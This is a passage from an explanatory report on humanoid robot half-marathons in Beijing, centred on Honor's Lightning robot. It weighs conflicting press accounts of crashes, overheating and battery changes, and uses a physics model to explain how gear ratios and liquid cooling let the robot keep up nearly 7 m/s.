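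Honor has also not disclosed how it made its map, how often its software updated the robot's position, what speed limits it set, or how many times people intervened during each run. The winning time is evidence that Lightning could follow the course at nearly 7 metres per second, but without these details it is unclear how well the robot would have coped if the course had changed overnight.

### Whether self-navigation cost time

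The fastest remote-controlled Lightning finished in 48:19 and the fastest self-navigating one in 50:26. Self-navigation may have caused some of this difference of 2 minutes 7 seconds. A robot without a precise estimate of its position may need to slow down for turns, and small corrections can lengthen its path. If the self-navigating robot's path were 1% longer, it would run an extra 211 m, which takes about 30 seconds at its average speed.

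But the two times belong to different robots, as both Tao and colleagues and Jones (2026), in *Robot runners beat humans in Beijing half-marathon*, make clear. Jones calls the self-navigating robot Shandian, the design's Chinese name, and the remote-controlled one Lightning. Two robots of the same design can have motors and batteries in different condition. Honor also had good reason to run its self-navigating robots more cautiously, because remote-controlled times were multiplied by 1.2, which gave the self-navigating robots a large margin.

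Honor's three self-navigating medallists were the same design under the same form of control, but their finishing times were spread over 2 minutes 35 seconds. That spread is larger than the gap between the fastest robot in each category, so a two-minute difference between two Lightnings needs no special explanation.

The winner also lost time when it crashed into a barricade and fell during the last stretch, and people helped it up, according to Smithsonian magazine. The crash may have had nothing to do with the robot's normal running speed. No report gives the length of the stop. If it took 30 seconds, the remaining gap would be 97 seconds, or about 3% of the winning time, but if it took two minutes, the gap would almost disappear. Self-navigation might have caused the crash, if the robot misjudged its position, or the robot might have stumbled in a way that would have sent a remote-controlled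 robot into the same barrier.

Reports often call every Honor robot Lightning, so they may have attributed the fall to the wrong one. If the remote-controlled robot fell, it would have finished even faster without the fall, and the gap would have been wider than two minutes. The results are therefore compatible with autonomy adding a negligible amount of time, or more than the observed gap.

A proper test would run one robot repeatedly over the same course at the same speed setting, alternating between a human operator and its own navigation. The organisers may already have some useful data, since Qianxun reports that every robot wore a badge that transmitted its position, speed, distance and time. Those records could show how long the winner stood still, whether it slowed more than the 48:19 robot in the turns, and how much farther it ran.

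## Falls, overheating and battery changes on the course

### The Honor robot that crashed

The Lightning that hit a barrier and fell near the finish in 2026 was almost certainly the remote-controlled robot that finished in 48:19, although several reports identify it as the winner.

The best evidence on the crash is Gizmodo's *This Goofy Humanoid Robot Can Run a Half Marathon Faster Than You*, which describes a video of it. The robot veers into the advertising boards on the final straight, spins a full turn in the air and lies in a heap while several men run out to help. Gizmodo adds that this robot, contrary to the video's caption, finished in 48:19, and that the self-navigating winner had no such trouble. BroBible also attributes the crash to the remote-controlled robot.

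Scientific American, Smithsonian magazine and New Atlas' *Robot smashes human record in half-marathon* (2026) attribute the crash to the winner, while other accounts attribute it to the runner-up. But Smithsonian magazine relies on the New York Times, and New Atlas illustrates its description of the winner with a Chinese television post about the 48:19 robot. Semafor's *China's robot half marathon shows off humanoid advances* (2026) describes the two robots as a single winner that had crashed and was under remote control. Honor's robots looked almost identical, so they were easy to confuse.

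The remote-controlled robot's time of 48:19 includes a fall and a wait for help, while the winner's 50:26 probably includes neither, so the crash narrowed the gap between them. The medals would probably have been the same without the crash. With the 1.2 multiplier, the remote-controlled robot needed to finish in about 44:10 to take third place, so it missed a medal because of the crash only if it lost more than four minutes.

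### How much of the race reporters saw

Most failures went unexplained, and reporters disagreed even about a crash in front of the cameras at the finish. In 2025, 14 of the 20 teams did not finish, and reporters and engineers explained what stopped about five of those 14. In 2026, by Tao and colleagues' count, 55 of 102 teams did not finish, and reporters described how only two or three of those runs ended.

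The reported locations of falls partly reflect where reporters were standing. Four of the falls and collisions reported in 2026 have a known location: one at the start, one near the finish, one just beyond it and one at a roundabout.

Spectacular failures, such as a robot shattering, also get more coverage, so a robot that slows down and runs out of time may go unnoticed. The robot from the start-up Cyan Robotics timed out after 1.8 km in 2025. A month later, the company's marketing director, Bai Zhaoyang, discussed what had gone wrong in *Robot Marathon Just the Start* (2025), for which Sixth Tone interviewed four of the start-ups that had competed. Accounts like these can show that a kind of failure happened, but not how often.

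The leading robots are not a representative sample either. Scientific American wrote that the 2026 machines "were fast and held together", which fits Honor's six better than the whole field. The judges who followed the robots kept records, but no complete log has been found. The Beijing Municipal Government does not list falls among the things the judges recorded, so even a complete log might not show how many there were.

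The table sorts the reported problems by apparent cause. Some of the causes are guesses, because an overheated motor that cuts out can make a robot fall in much the same way as a stumble.

| Apparent cause | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Balance | A Unitree G1 fell at the start; Huan Huan collapsed soon after it; Tiangong Ultra fell once | One robot tripped at the start; others staggered |
| Steering or navigation | A robot with fans on its arms hit a barricade | A Lightning hit a barrier near the finish; another robot hit a fence; some went the wrong way |
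| Heat | Little Giant emitted smoke; Cyan's motors triggered their protection mode | Lightning's battery reportedly needed ice packs |
| Battery or power | Tiangong Ultra needed three battery changes | Some robots suddenly slowed to a walk |
| Broken parts | A Noetix robot lost its head; Noetix found a wiring fault before the race | The robot that tripped at the start broke apart |
| Lost communication | No clear case | No clear case |

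### Falls, collisions and wrong turns

After a Unitree G1 fell at the start line in 2025, Unitree blamed the customer that had entered it, saying the customer had not used Unitree's algorithms, according to Bloomberg. Unitree had an interest in blaming the customer, but if its account is right, the fall is weak evidence about the software Unitree supplies. The same caution applies to 2026, when other teams also raced Unitree-based robots.

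Two other robots went down early in 2025 and did not continue. Huan Huan, which had a mannequin-like head, collapsed soon after the start and scattered its suit of armour over the track. A large robot resembling the Japanese cartoon machine Gundam lost control and hit the barricade between the robots and the human runners. Asia Times reported that it used four fans to drive itself forward and crashed within seconds. Bloomberg described the fans as attached around its arms. A push that high above the feet tends to tip a robot over as well as move it forward, which may be why it crashed.

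Tiangong Ultra's single fall came much later, at about 15 km. The distance comes from an AI-generated digest of Caixin's *Beijing’s Half-Marathon Robots Prove to be Also-Rans. But They’ll Be Back* (2025), so it is less certain than the fall itself, which Bloomberg also reported. Heat or wear might have contributed to a fall that late, but it could equally have been a bad step.

The 2026 race also began with a fall. The Associated Press reported that one robot "fell flat at the start line", and New Atlas reported that it broke into pieces, which a crew collected with a stretcher. BGR's *A Humanoid Robot From China Beat The World's Half-Marathon Record* mentions a Unitree robot that left the race on a stretcher. This may have been the same robot.

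Steering problems were more prominent in 2026 than the year before. Asia Business Daily's *Humanoid Robot Threatens Human Record*, citing the South Korean news agency Yonhap, describes a robot that failed to avoid a fence at a roundabout, fell and broke down. Others went the wrong way and nearly hit their rivals, staggered, or suddenly slowed to a walk. The newspaper suggests faults in direction control or power, but the cause is hard to tell by watching. A robot heading the wrong way may have misjudged its position, its operator may have made a mistake, or the radio link may have failed. None of these reports traces a particular failure to lost communication, but it may still have happened.

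The cause of Lightning's crash on the final straight is slightly easier to narrow down because a person was steering. That makes a faulty map unlikely and leaves the operator, the radio link and the robot itself. The spectator nico-tech-shenzhen writes in *I watched 100 humanoid robots run a half marathon in Beijing* that the last part of the course was difficult for self-navigating robots too. It ran through a park-like area, and the shaking of a running robot makes it harder for the sensors to get a steady view.

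Robots moving at several metres per second need room to stop after the finish line. An Associated Press photograph published by WYSU (2026) shows a robot crashing into a board after crossing the line.

Teams could correct a straying robot by hand, within limits. Asia Business Daily reports that the organisers moved a self-navigating team into the remote-controlled category after more than three unauthorised interventions. A robot could therefore finish as self-navigating after up to three such interventions, in addition to the help the rules allowed, so the 18 self-navigating finishes were not necessarily unaided.

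### Overheating

In the most visible case of overheating in 2025, the robot Little Giant paused briefly after smoke came out of its head, according to Bloomberg. Asia Times made the incident sound more serious, writing that a small student-built robot, presumably Little Giant, "overheated and went up in smoke". Little Giant did not finish the course, but overheating was not the main reason. Its team had only intended it to run the first three miles, and at its pace of 1.4 miles per hour, the whole course would have taken more than nine hours.

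Cyan's account is more informative. Bai told Sixth Tone that the robot's motors could exceed 80 °C and trigger a protection mode, a problem that standard laboratory tests might never have revealed. Cyan had not designed the robot for long-distance running and did not expect it to finish. Bai also said the control systems drifted and small design flaws became serious risks. Cyan has since upgraded its hardware and algorithms, though Bai did not explain how. As a marketing director, Bai has little reason to invent faults in Cyan's product, so the admissions are more credible than the assurance that the company has dealt with those faults.

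Some teams sprayed their robots with water, which cools the outside of a motor as it evaporates. Most of the heat comes from the windings inside, so how fast that heat reaches the surface limits how much a spray helps.

According to the digest of Caixin's report, part of the problem was that few suppliers made parts specifically for humanoids. Manufacturers built their own or adapted components from industrial robots, which led to overheating and instability. An industrial arm is usually bolted to the floor, so its joints don't have to keep a body from falling at every step.

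Many more teams prepared for heat in 2026. nico-tech-shenzhen saw robots cooled with dry ice or circulating liquid, and others that carried cooling systems on their backs and ran leaning forward. China Today reported that liquid cooling lowered the running temperature of the main joints from 70–80 °C to around 60 °C. If those robots had the same 80 °C limit as Cyan's, their margin would have grown from at most 10 degrees to about 20. This comparison is rough because China Today does not identify the teams and the sensors may have been in different places.

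Cooling the joints does not necessarily cool the battery. In *A Humanoid Robot Just Broke the Half-Marathon World Record*, Landes wrote that technicians in golf carts rushed ice packs to Lightning's overheating battery. This is plausible, since China Today also mentions overheated batteries as a reason for staff to step in. But Landes makes the sweeping claim that more than 100 robots made pit stops for cooling, and does not distinguish between Honor's several Lightnings, so the article is weak evidence about the winner.

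### Broken parts and replacement robots

A Noetix robot lost its head in a fall during the 2025 race, according to the digest of Caixin's report. Ngo (2025), in *70% of humanoids fail to finish world’s first humanoid half-marathon*, also mentions detached limbs. Handlers made some repairs with duct tape. A remote-controlled robot doesn't need a camera to run, so it can keep going without its head if the sensors and computers it uses for balance are in its body.

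Noetix also had a fault that a race-day count of breakdowns would miss. Tan Bangyu, an algorithm engineer there, told Sixth Tone that the team discovered a wiring problem two days before the race and stayed up all night to fix it. The company had only a month to prepare, and both of its entries finished.

Replacing robots obscured other failures. According to the digest, five of the six teams that finished in 2025 had replaced their robot. If so, only one robot covered the entire course, almost certainly Tiangong Ultra. X02's finish without a battery change would also be less impressive, because a replacement robot comes with its own battery.

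Tan said a single N2 had covered 21 km in under three and a half hours in testing, but the company's faster entry, the runner-up, took 3:37 in the race. One replacement, with its 10-minute penalty, would be enough to explain the difference, but so would a slower pace on an unfamiliar road.

Zhu Fangwen, whose investment firm has backed both Noetix and Unitree, considered repair time, durability and energy efficiency more important than speed at this stage. The 2026 rules reflected some of these concerns. According to nico-tech-shenzhen, teams could do maintenance at designated points but received a time penalty for repairing a robot elsewhere. Robots could therefore be repaired and still finish, so the list of finishers alone does not show how many needed repairs.

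The other two start-ups that spoke to Sixth Tone were less specific about faults. Li Qingdu, founder of X02's maker DroidUp, said only that the company had been unsure whether its new technical approach would hold up. Zhang Zihao of High Torque Robotics pointed to remaining gaps between simulation and real-world use. Zhang expected robots to become smaller, which would make them safer and more energy-efficient. Lightning, the robot on the 2026 podium, was not small at 169 cm tall, but a smaller robot may still be the better choice for a team that cares more about cost or safety than speed.

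### Battery changes

Tiangong Ultra changed batteries three times in 2025. *Chinese humanoid robot completes half-marathon in 2 hours 40 minutes* (Zhao, 2025) quotes Ren Yawei, of the robot's maker, confirming the three changes, and TechNode's *Beijing hosts world's first half marathon for humanoid robots* (2025) gives the same number. Including the one it started with, the robot used four batteries, averaging 5.3 km and 40 minutes each. Bloomberg wrote that it needed "three batteries".

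A month after the race, Tan said battery life was Noetix's biggest technical problem. The company was working on energy efficiency and longer-lasting batteries, but Tan warned that neither would improve quickly.

In 2026 one team changed its robot's battery only once, according to China Today, so each battery lasted 10.5 km on average, twice as far as Tiangong Ultra's did in 2025. China Today does not name the team or give its time, so some of the gain may have come from running faster rather than from longer-lasting batteries. Each battery would have had to last 25 minutes at the 2026 winner's pace, less than Tiangong Ultra's lasted, or 80 minutes at Tiangong Ultra's 2025 pace.

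China Today reports that teams also cut battery changes to under 10 seconds and no longer had to restart the robot. A restart takes time because the computers have to reload their software, and a self-navigating robot then has to determine its position. One way to avoid a restart is to keep a second power source connected while the main battery is out.

Three 10-second battery changes would add half a minute to a run, or a little more with slowing down and speeding up. That is roughly the gap between first and second place in 2026, so one change more or less could affect which of two Lightnings finishes first. Battery changes matter far less to the comparison between the two years. Nobody reported how long Tiangong Ultra's three changes took in 2025, but even at five minutes each they would account for only 15 of the 110 minutes between the two winning times.

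## What the makers disclosed about their hardware

Neither maker has published a full specification of its winning robot. Honor's product page for Lightning (model name D1) gives no mass, torque or battery capacity. Most of the available figures come from engineers who spoke to reporters. *Honor's Robot Smashes Human Record at World's Second Half-Marathon for Androids* (Liu and Hu, 2026) attributes the peak torque to an unnamed test and development engineer at Honor. Du Xiaodi, who gave the leg length to the Associated Press, has almost the same job title, so both figures may come from the same person.

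The table compares the two winners as they raced. Empty cells mean that no reliable figure exists.

| Feature | Tiangong Ultra, April 2025 | Lightning, April 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | about 1.8 m | 1.69 m | Makers' statements |
| Mass | about 55 kg | | Maker's statement |
| Effective leg length | | 0.95 m | Maker's statement |
| Number of joints | | | |
| Peak torque | | 400 Nm | Maker's statement |
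| Cooling | | Closed liquid circuit | Maker's statement |
| Battery | Four in turn during the race | Two, with hot swapping | Maker's statement for Tiangong Ultra, press digest for Lightning |
| Top speed | 3.3 m/s (12 km/h) | | Maker's statement |
| Average race speed | 2.19 m/s | 6.97 m/s | Race timing |

Only the last row was measured during the race. The makers had no obvious reason to misstate heights, but peak torque depends on how long the motor has to hold it and at what temperature, and Honor has specified neither.

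Some published figures for Lightning belong to other robots. Live Science's *Humanoid robots have outpaced human runners in the half-marathon* (2026) attributes the 48:19 run to an 80 kg Honor humanoid with 20 degrees of freedom, or independent joint movements. That is the robot Honor showed in Barcelona in March 2026, which had a top speed of 4 km/h and would have needed more than five hours to finish. Other accounts identify the 48:19 robot as a second Lightning, so the 80 kg figure is not evidence of Lightning's weight.

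The Next Web reports that Honor gave Lightning's running speed as four metres per second. At that speed a half marathon takes 88 minutes, so the figure must describe another robot or an earlier stage of development. Later in the year Honor announced a top speed of 14.5 m/s, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026). That figure would overstate Lightning's speed in the half marathon, because it goes with a 100 m time of 9.32 seconds and Honor had reportedly lengthened the legs by then.

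Liu and Hu's engineer called the 400 Nm the motor's torque, but it is probably the torque of the whole actuator, after the gears have multiplied the motor's output. A bare motor small enough for a robot's leg would normally produce far less. The engineer did not say which joint the figure was for.

Lightning did not need that much torque just to reach its racing speed. Huang and colleagues' sprinting robot ran slightly faster over 100 m with a peak torque of 330 Nm. A stronger joint helps over a long distance because it can work further below its limit at the same pace. But Honor has not published how much torque Lightning's joints can sustain for 50 minutes, which would be more useful than the peak figure.

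### Why longer legs are not enough

Du said Honor modelled Lightning's legs on those of outstanding athletes. Zhang (2026) reports in *Chinese technology enterprise HONOR (荣耀) robot "Lightning" wins Yizhuang Half Marathon* that the engineers shifted the centres of rotation to give an effective leg length of 0.95 m. A leg swings from its hip joint, so placing that joint higher lengthens the swing without making the robot taller. Lightning's legs are 56% of its height.

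Running speed is the length of each step multiplied by the number of steps per second. If two robots take steps at the same rate and swing their legs through the same angles, the one with longer legs goes faster in proportion. Tiangong Ultra's leg length is unpublished, but the comparison can run backwards from the speeds. Lightning's average was 3.18 times as high, so for leg length alone to explain the difference, Tiangong Ultra's legs would have measured:

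0.95 m ÷ 3.18 ≈ 0.30 m

No robot 1.8 m tall with ordinary human proportions has legs that short. If the robot's legs had instead measured 0.80 m, still short for its height, lengthening them to 0.95 m would have raised its speed by 19%, to 2.6 m/s, and it would have finished in about two and a quarter hours. The 19% gain is generous, because longer legs, like longer pendulums, tend to swing more slowly. If the whole gait slowed in that way, speed would rise only with the square root of leg length, a gain of 9%.

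The rest of the increase has to come from quicker steps and longer flights between them, which both require more from the motors. Suppose Lightning's leg swings through 60 degrees while its foot is on the ground. The body then travels about 0.95 m over that foot, which takes 0.14 seconds at race pace. If each step covers two metres, the robot has a foot on the ground slightly less than half the time. The upward push has to average the robot's weight over a whole step, so the leg has to push with about twice that weight, on average, during each contact.

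The 60 degrees and the two-metre step are assumptions, but any robot running at this speed has to push harder in less time, then bring the leg forward quickly enough for the next landing. Longer legs help by keeping the foot on the ground longer, but they also increase the torque that a force at the foot puts on the hip motor.

The engineers behind Tiangong Ultra explained their improvement with a different emphasis. Zhao Wen, an algorithm engineer at the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, told China Today about upgrades to motion control, communications and perception, with software that adjusted the rate and length of the robot's steps. The team had also worked on hardware before the 2025 race, addressing the robot's weight and the heat in its joints, according to the Beijing Municipal Government. The emphasis may differ partly because Zhao works on algorithms and Du tests hardware.

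### Heavy hips and light feet

Anyone can see roughly where Lightning's weight is without relying on Honor's statements. Yanran Ding, the Michigan roboticist, told Scientific American that the fastest robots had "huge hip and knee motors" but a lean upper body, with light shins and feet. Their arms were small, though big enough to help with balance. When one leg swings forward, it twists the body, and an arm swinging the other way counters the twist. Live Science reports that Lightning's arms have simple, blade-like ends instead of hands.

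Ding said the shins and feet are light to reduce the energy a runner loses at every footfall. The ground stops the foot almost at once, turning its kinetic energy into vibration, sound and heat. The motors must then replace that energy for the next step. The torso loses much less energy because the leg bends and slows it gradually.

The energy lost at each landing is half the moving mass times the square of its speed. In an invented example, a foot and lower shin with a combined mass of 2 kg land at 3 m/s and lose 9 joules. Halving the mass would save 4.5 joules a step, or about 16 watts at three and a half steps a second. A controller can also reduce the loss by pulling the foot backward just before it lands, so that it meets the ground more slowly.

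At Lightning's speed, a light foot probably saves more energy during the swing than at landing. While a foot is on the ground, it moves backward relative to the body at the robot's running speed. The leg then has to stop that motion and throw the foot forward. At 6.97 m/s, each kilogram at the foot has about 24 joules of energy relative to the body, compared with 2.4 joules at Tiangong Ultra's 2025 average speed. Extra weight in the feet therefore takes about ten times as much energy to swing at the 2026 pace. Weight near the hip adds little to the effort of swinging the leg because it hardly moves relative to the body.

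Honor also describes the body as aerodynamic. An upright body of Lightning's size would meet air resistance of roughly 10 newtons at 7 m/s, about the weight of a litre of water. A smoother shape could reduce that resistance somewhat, but it can't account for much of the difference between the two winners.

Nobody outside Honor has published the weights of Lightning's separate parts, so Ding's account of the layout is still an inference from the robot's appearance. The account fits the mechanics well, and weighing the parts would be an easy way to check it.

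### How Honor cooled the motors

Yan Bin, Honor's chief robot architect, said at a press conference in July 2026 that a humanoid's joints easily exceed 100 °C when it runs fast for a long time, which limits its speed and endurance. China Youth Daily reports that Yan's team chose liquid cooling after repeated discussions and experiments. Coolant covers the main heat-producing areas of the actuators, and Lightning carries what Yan called a liquid-cooling backpack.

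The system pumps fluid around a closed circuit. The fluid picks up heat in channels at the motors, releases it into the air through a radiator, and returns to the motors. The radiator is presumably in the backpack, because a robot's back has more room for one than its legs do. The motors can stay compact because the radiator, which has a larger surface, gets rid of their heat.

Channels close to a motor's windings shorten the path heat takes through metal and insulation, which spraying water on the casing does not. Ding compared the system to the liquid cooling in a high-end desktop computer and to an air conditioner. The desktop is the better comparison because a radiator can only cool the fluid towards the temperature of the surrounding air, whereas an air conditioner can cool a room below the outside temperature.

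Honor's engineer told Liu and Hu that the pump moved more than four litres a minute. Live Science describes two small high-speed pumps with flow rates of up to six litres a minute, but doesn't specify whether that is for each pump or both combined. Both figures could be right if six litres is the pumps' maximum and the flow through the finished system is closer to four, because narrow channels slow the fluid.

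Cooling power depends on more than the flow rate. If each of the four large leg motors, one at each hip and knee, has its own circuit and an equal share of the flow, it receives about a litre a minute. A litre of water a minute can carry away 350 watts while warming by five degrees, so the pumps are unlikely to limit the cooling. The radiator must then pass that heat to the air, but Honor's account doesn't include the radiator's size or the temperature of the fluid reaching it.

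China Today reported joint temperatures of 70–80 °C before liquid cooling and around 60 °C with it, but these were probably not measured on Lightning. The article attributes them only to "some teams", and even the higher temperatures are well below the 100 °C that Yan described. The figures may come from slower robots, or from sensors on the outside of the joint rather than near the windings.

One of those teams may have been Tiangong Ultra's. AMDT Lab's *Development of Integrated Liquid Cooling Joint Actuators for Humaniod Robot Applications* lists both Lightning and Tiangong among the 2026 entrants that actively cooled their joints. The lab develops liquid-cooled actuators, so it has an interest in presenting the method as widespread. If the list is right, active cooling was not enough on its own to produce Lightning's 50-minute half marathon, though it may have been necessary. Tiangong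 Ultra took 1:15 in 2026, less than half its 2025 time but still almost 25 minutes behind Lightning.

### Batteries that teams could change without a restart

An AI-generated digest accompanying Caixin's *Chinese-Built Robot Wins Beijing Half-Marathon* (2026) says that Lightning has two hot-swappable batteries, so a technician can remove one while the robot stays on. This is consistent with China Today's report of quick battery changes without a restart, though China Today does not name Honor there either.

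The capacity and weight of the batteries are not public, and no reliable report gives the number of times the winner, Honor's Lightning, changed them. The rules allowed up to three changes on the course without a penalty, so each battery may have had to last only a quarter of the distance. Lightning also may not have been running at maximum power, since a remote-controlled robot of the same model went faster. The finishing time therefore does not support Live Science's inference that Honor's batteries could sustain more than 50 minutes of continuous running at maximum power.

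Hot swapping also makes it reasonable to carry smaller batteries. If a swap takes only a few seconds, a team can lighten the robot by stopping once or twice more. Whether Honor did this is unknown.

### What came from phones and from suppliers

Honor assembled its robot team only about a year before the race. By April 2026 the team had more than 200 members in Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen, according to Zhang. Honor credits its experience with smartphones for how quickly it beat established robotics companies.

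Yan, for example, designed the architecture of Honor's phones before moving to robots in 2025. According to Red Star News (2026), Yan thinks folding phones were good preparation because engineers have to make structure, electronics, software and antennas work together in a thin but reliable body. Many of the improvements came from refining parts at the scale of micrometres. A humanoid requires similar coordination, but with far larger forces.

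The claims about specific parts are harder to assess. Live Science and Zhang both describe the cooling system as adapted from smartphones. A phone gives off a few watts of heat and a running robot's motors give off far more, so Honor is very unlikely to have reused phone components unchanged. Skill in making thin channels, small pumps and reliable seals would be more useful. Caixin's digest also lists "durable folding-phone hinges" among Lightning's features, but it does not specify whether the robot contains phone hinges or uses the same materials and methods in its joints.

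Honor gains from this story because it sells phones. In October 2026 it said its forthcoming WIN2 series would use core technology shared with Lightning to keep performance steady under heavy loads, according to 凤凰网's *荣耀闪电机器人首次同框萨维与赵家驹，WIN2系列将搭载同源技术* (2026). Honor did not name the technology in the announcement. Yan's account of methods is more convincing than the slogan that phone parts built a champion, because it explains how a team of phone engineers could become useful so quickly.

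It is also unclear how much Honor developed itself. In a recruiting notice carried by Harvard career services, Honor claims that it developed everything in-house in less than a year, from the motors and structure to the control and perception software. Du was more careful, telling the Associated Press that the cooling system was "largely" developed in-house. At least one sensor came from another company, RoboSense, which says it supplied the LiDAR that Lightning used in August.

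These statements need not conflict, because a company can design a motor and still buy its magnets and bearings. Kang Yu of the investment company Shoucheng Holdings told Caixin that Honor had an advantage in its supply chain. For a team with a year to build several robots, getting a revised part from a supplier within days could matter as much as any invention. But Honor has not published a list of suppliers, so outsiders cannot tell which parts rivals could buy and which they would have to develop.

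Shang Yangxing, chief executive of the motion-control company BridgeDP Robotics, also attributed Honor's win to hardware engineering and investment rather than a breakthrough. Shang sells motion systems to robot makers, and so has a commercial reason to say that the next challenge is getting robots to cope with varied surroundings. But Shang's explanation of the win matches what Honor has disclosed. Liquid cooling, light shins and quick-change batteries were all known ideas, and Honor's achievement was making them work together for 50 minutes.

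### 40,000 tests over 3,000 kilometres

Caixin's digest says that Honor's team ran 40,000 tests covering 3,000 km. The average test would have been 75 m long, or about 11 seconds at race pace. A motor can keep heating up for many minutes, so tests of that length would reveal little about whether the robot could finish a half marathon.

The average may be misleading. Honor's robots could have run 100 half marathons, or 2,110 km, and still had 890 km left for 39,900 shorter tests. Some tests may not have involved running. Over a full year, 40,000 tests would be about 110 a day, which would be plausible if the count includes checks of single joints or short trials of new software on several robots.

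If most of the distance came from long runs, 3,000 km would be enough to measure reliability. Over that distance, a robot with a 2% risk of falling in each kilometre would fall about 60 times and one with a 0.5% risk about 15 times, a difference engineers could easily detect. They could also see which screws loosened and which cables wore through, then repeat the run with a stronger part.

Honor presumably kept changing the design, which would make the distance less informative, because a fall by an early prototype is weak evidence about the robot that raced. The digest omits the most useful figures, which would be how far the final version ran before the race and how many times it fell or overheated during those runs.

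## What a physical model says about gears and heat

Honor has disclosed too little to explain how Lightning kept up nearly 7 metres per second for 50 minutes without overheating. Avik De, an engineer who wrote a doctoral thesis on hopping and running robots, used basic physics to estimate the power and heat involved in *The Secret to Marathon-Winning Humanoid Robots* (IEEE Spectrum, June 2026). De concluded that the performance required no "magical leaps in technology", but that Lightning could not have sustained its pace without liquid cooling.

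Of the two main leg motors in De's model, the knee motor pushes against the ground and the hip motor swings the leg forward. Running faster takes more torque from both, as De wrote in an earlier version of the article, *Honor's humanoid ran the fastest half-marathon* (2026).

De estimated the diameter of Lightning's hip and knee motors at roughly 110 to 150 mm. De used the approximate parameters of the ILM115x25, a commercial motor from the German company TQ, as a stand-in.

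### How torque becomes heat

De's model uses a standard law for the heat that current produces in a motor's windings:

Q = (τ ÷ Km)²

Q is the heat in watts, and τ is the motor's torque in newton-metres before the gears multiply it. Km is the motor constant, which measures how much torque a motor produces for a given amount of heat, so a motor with a higher constant runs cooler for the same torque.

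The data sheet for De's stand-in, TQ-Systems' *Motor Parameters ILM115x25* (2019), gives a motor constant of 0.87 and a rated torque of 3.9 Nm. Putting these into the law gives:

(3.9 ÷ 0.87)² ≈ 20 W

The data sheet lists 20.9 W of copper losses at that torque, so the law works well for this motor.

A heavier motor or higher gearing can reduce the heat. In De's approximation, the motor constant rises with the square root of the motor's mass if its overall dimensions stay the same, so a motor with twice the mass would produce the same torque with half the heat.

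### Why a leg has a best gear ratio

If the knee needs 200 Nm to push off, the stand-in motor would have to supply 6.7 Nm at a gear ratio of 30:1 and would give off 59 W of heat. At 45:1, it would supply 4.4 Nm and give off 26 W. The heat from pushing off falls with the square of the gear ratio, which seems to favour a very high ratio.

Swinging the leg, by contrast, favors a lower gear ratio. The gears multiply the acceleration of the rotor, the motor's spinning core, by the gear ratio, and they multiply its resistance at the joint by the same ratio. The resistance the rotor adds to the leg's swing therefore also grows with the square of the ratio. If the ILM115x25 drove the hip of a leg 0.95 m long, its rotor would add as much resistance as an extra 0.4 kg at the foot with a 30:1 ratio, or 0.9 kg with a 45:1 ratio. That would undo much of the benefit of Lightning's light shins and feet.

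A simplified formula shows how the two effects combine, with G as the gear ratio:

heat ≈ A ÷ G² + B × G²

A depends on how hard the leg has to push, and B depends on the rotor's inertia and how sharply the leg has to accelerate. The total is lowest at the gear ratio where the two terms are equal. At lower ratios the motors use too much current holding up the body, and at higher ratios they use too much spinning their own rotors.

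The best ratio depends on the motor as well as the gait. Ben Katz showed in *Electric motor scaling laws and inertia in robot actuators* that a small motor with high gearing and a large motor with low gearing can be almost equally hard to swing. In his example, a motor with half the diameter needs 2.8 times the gearing to produce the same joint torque with the same heat. Its rotor has an eighth of the inertia, but the extra gearing multiplies its effect at the joint by eight, so the inertia at the joint stays the same. Katz compared motors from TQ's catalogue and found that this held to within a factor of about 1.5, although their masses and gear ratios varied about a hundredfold.

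So the 45:1 ratio is not special in itself. For a given joint torque, the more basic trade-off in Katz's calculation is between heat and the inertia the leg has to carry. If better cooling lets a motor give off twice as much heat, a designer can choose a motor and gears with half the combined inertia. Liquid cooling can therefore make a leg quicker to swing as well as slower to overheat. The calculation treats the gears as weightless and frictionless, so a real robot would gain somewhat less.

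### Gears for running and gears for walking

De found that a gear ratio of 45:1 used the least power for running at 7 m/s. The whole robot would draw about 400 W, and its knee motor would produce about 150 W of heat. The best ratio was 30:1 for walking at 1.5 m/s, a more common job for a commercial humanoid.

In the model, running needs the higher ratio even though the leg also has to swing faster, evidently because running increases the push-off torque even more. In the simplified formula above, the best ratio rises only with the fourth root of A/B, so raising it from 30 to 45 takes a fivefold increase in A relative to B.

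A robot with walking gears would pay for them in a half marathon. De estimated that its knee motor would produce over 300 W at 7 m/s. The heat law makes it easy to check whether this fits the estimate for 45:1:

(30 ÷ 45)² ≈ 0.44

300 W × 0.44 ≈ 133 W

That is close to De's 150 W, and the difference could come from other losses or from rounding. Scaling the 150 W back to a 30:1 ratio gives 338 W, which also fits "over 300". Almost all the knee's heat in the model must therefore come from supporting the body, because heat from accelerating the rotor would have fallen at the lower ratio.

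De used this difference to explain why better-known makers such as Unitree did not keep up, and why a Unitree robot reportedly needed an ice backpack. The explanation is reasonable, but De did not give the gear ratios of Unitree's robots or any other competitor's. Lightning's leg motors are visibly much larger than those of Unitree's H1. A maker that wanted its robot to work in factories would have good reason to choose smaller motors, because large ones add weight, waste power when the robot stands or walks, and are more likely to bump into things.

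### What the heat means over 21 km

Lightning's winning run lasted 3,026 seconds. A knee motor producing heat at 150 W would produce about 454 kilojoules in that time. If the motor weighed 2 kg and kept all of this heat, it would warm by about 500 °C, assuming that each kilogram takes 450 joules to warm by one degree. A real motor would lose some heat to the air and would fail long before getting that hot.

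The table shows figures for the same knee motor with each set of gears. The heat outputs are De's, with "over 300 W" rounded down to 300 W. The other figures assume the same motor and plain water as the coolant.

| One knee motor at 7 m/s | 45:1 gears | 30:1 gears |
|---|---|---|
| Heat output | 150 W | 300 W |
| Total heat in 50:26 | 454 kJ | 908 kJ |
| Time to warm by 100 °C with no cooling | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |
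| Distance run in that time | 4.2 km | 2.1 km |
| Ice that would melt to absorb the total heat | 1.4 kg | 2.7 kg |
| Rise in water temperature at one litre a minute | 2.1 °C | 4.3 °C |

Over a 14-second sprint, the same motor at 45:1 would warm by little more than 2 °C on average. The windings would heat up faster than the rest of the motor, so all these times are overestimates. But the table shows how a design could show no problem over 100 m and still fail before 5 km. Heat measured in a small Unitree G1 on the track also climbed for most of the race.

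Ice works as a coolant, but with walking gears, two knee motors would need more than 5 kg of it for the full distance. The legs would have to carry that weight until the ice melted or the team replaced it.

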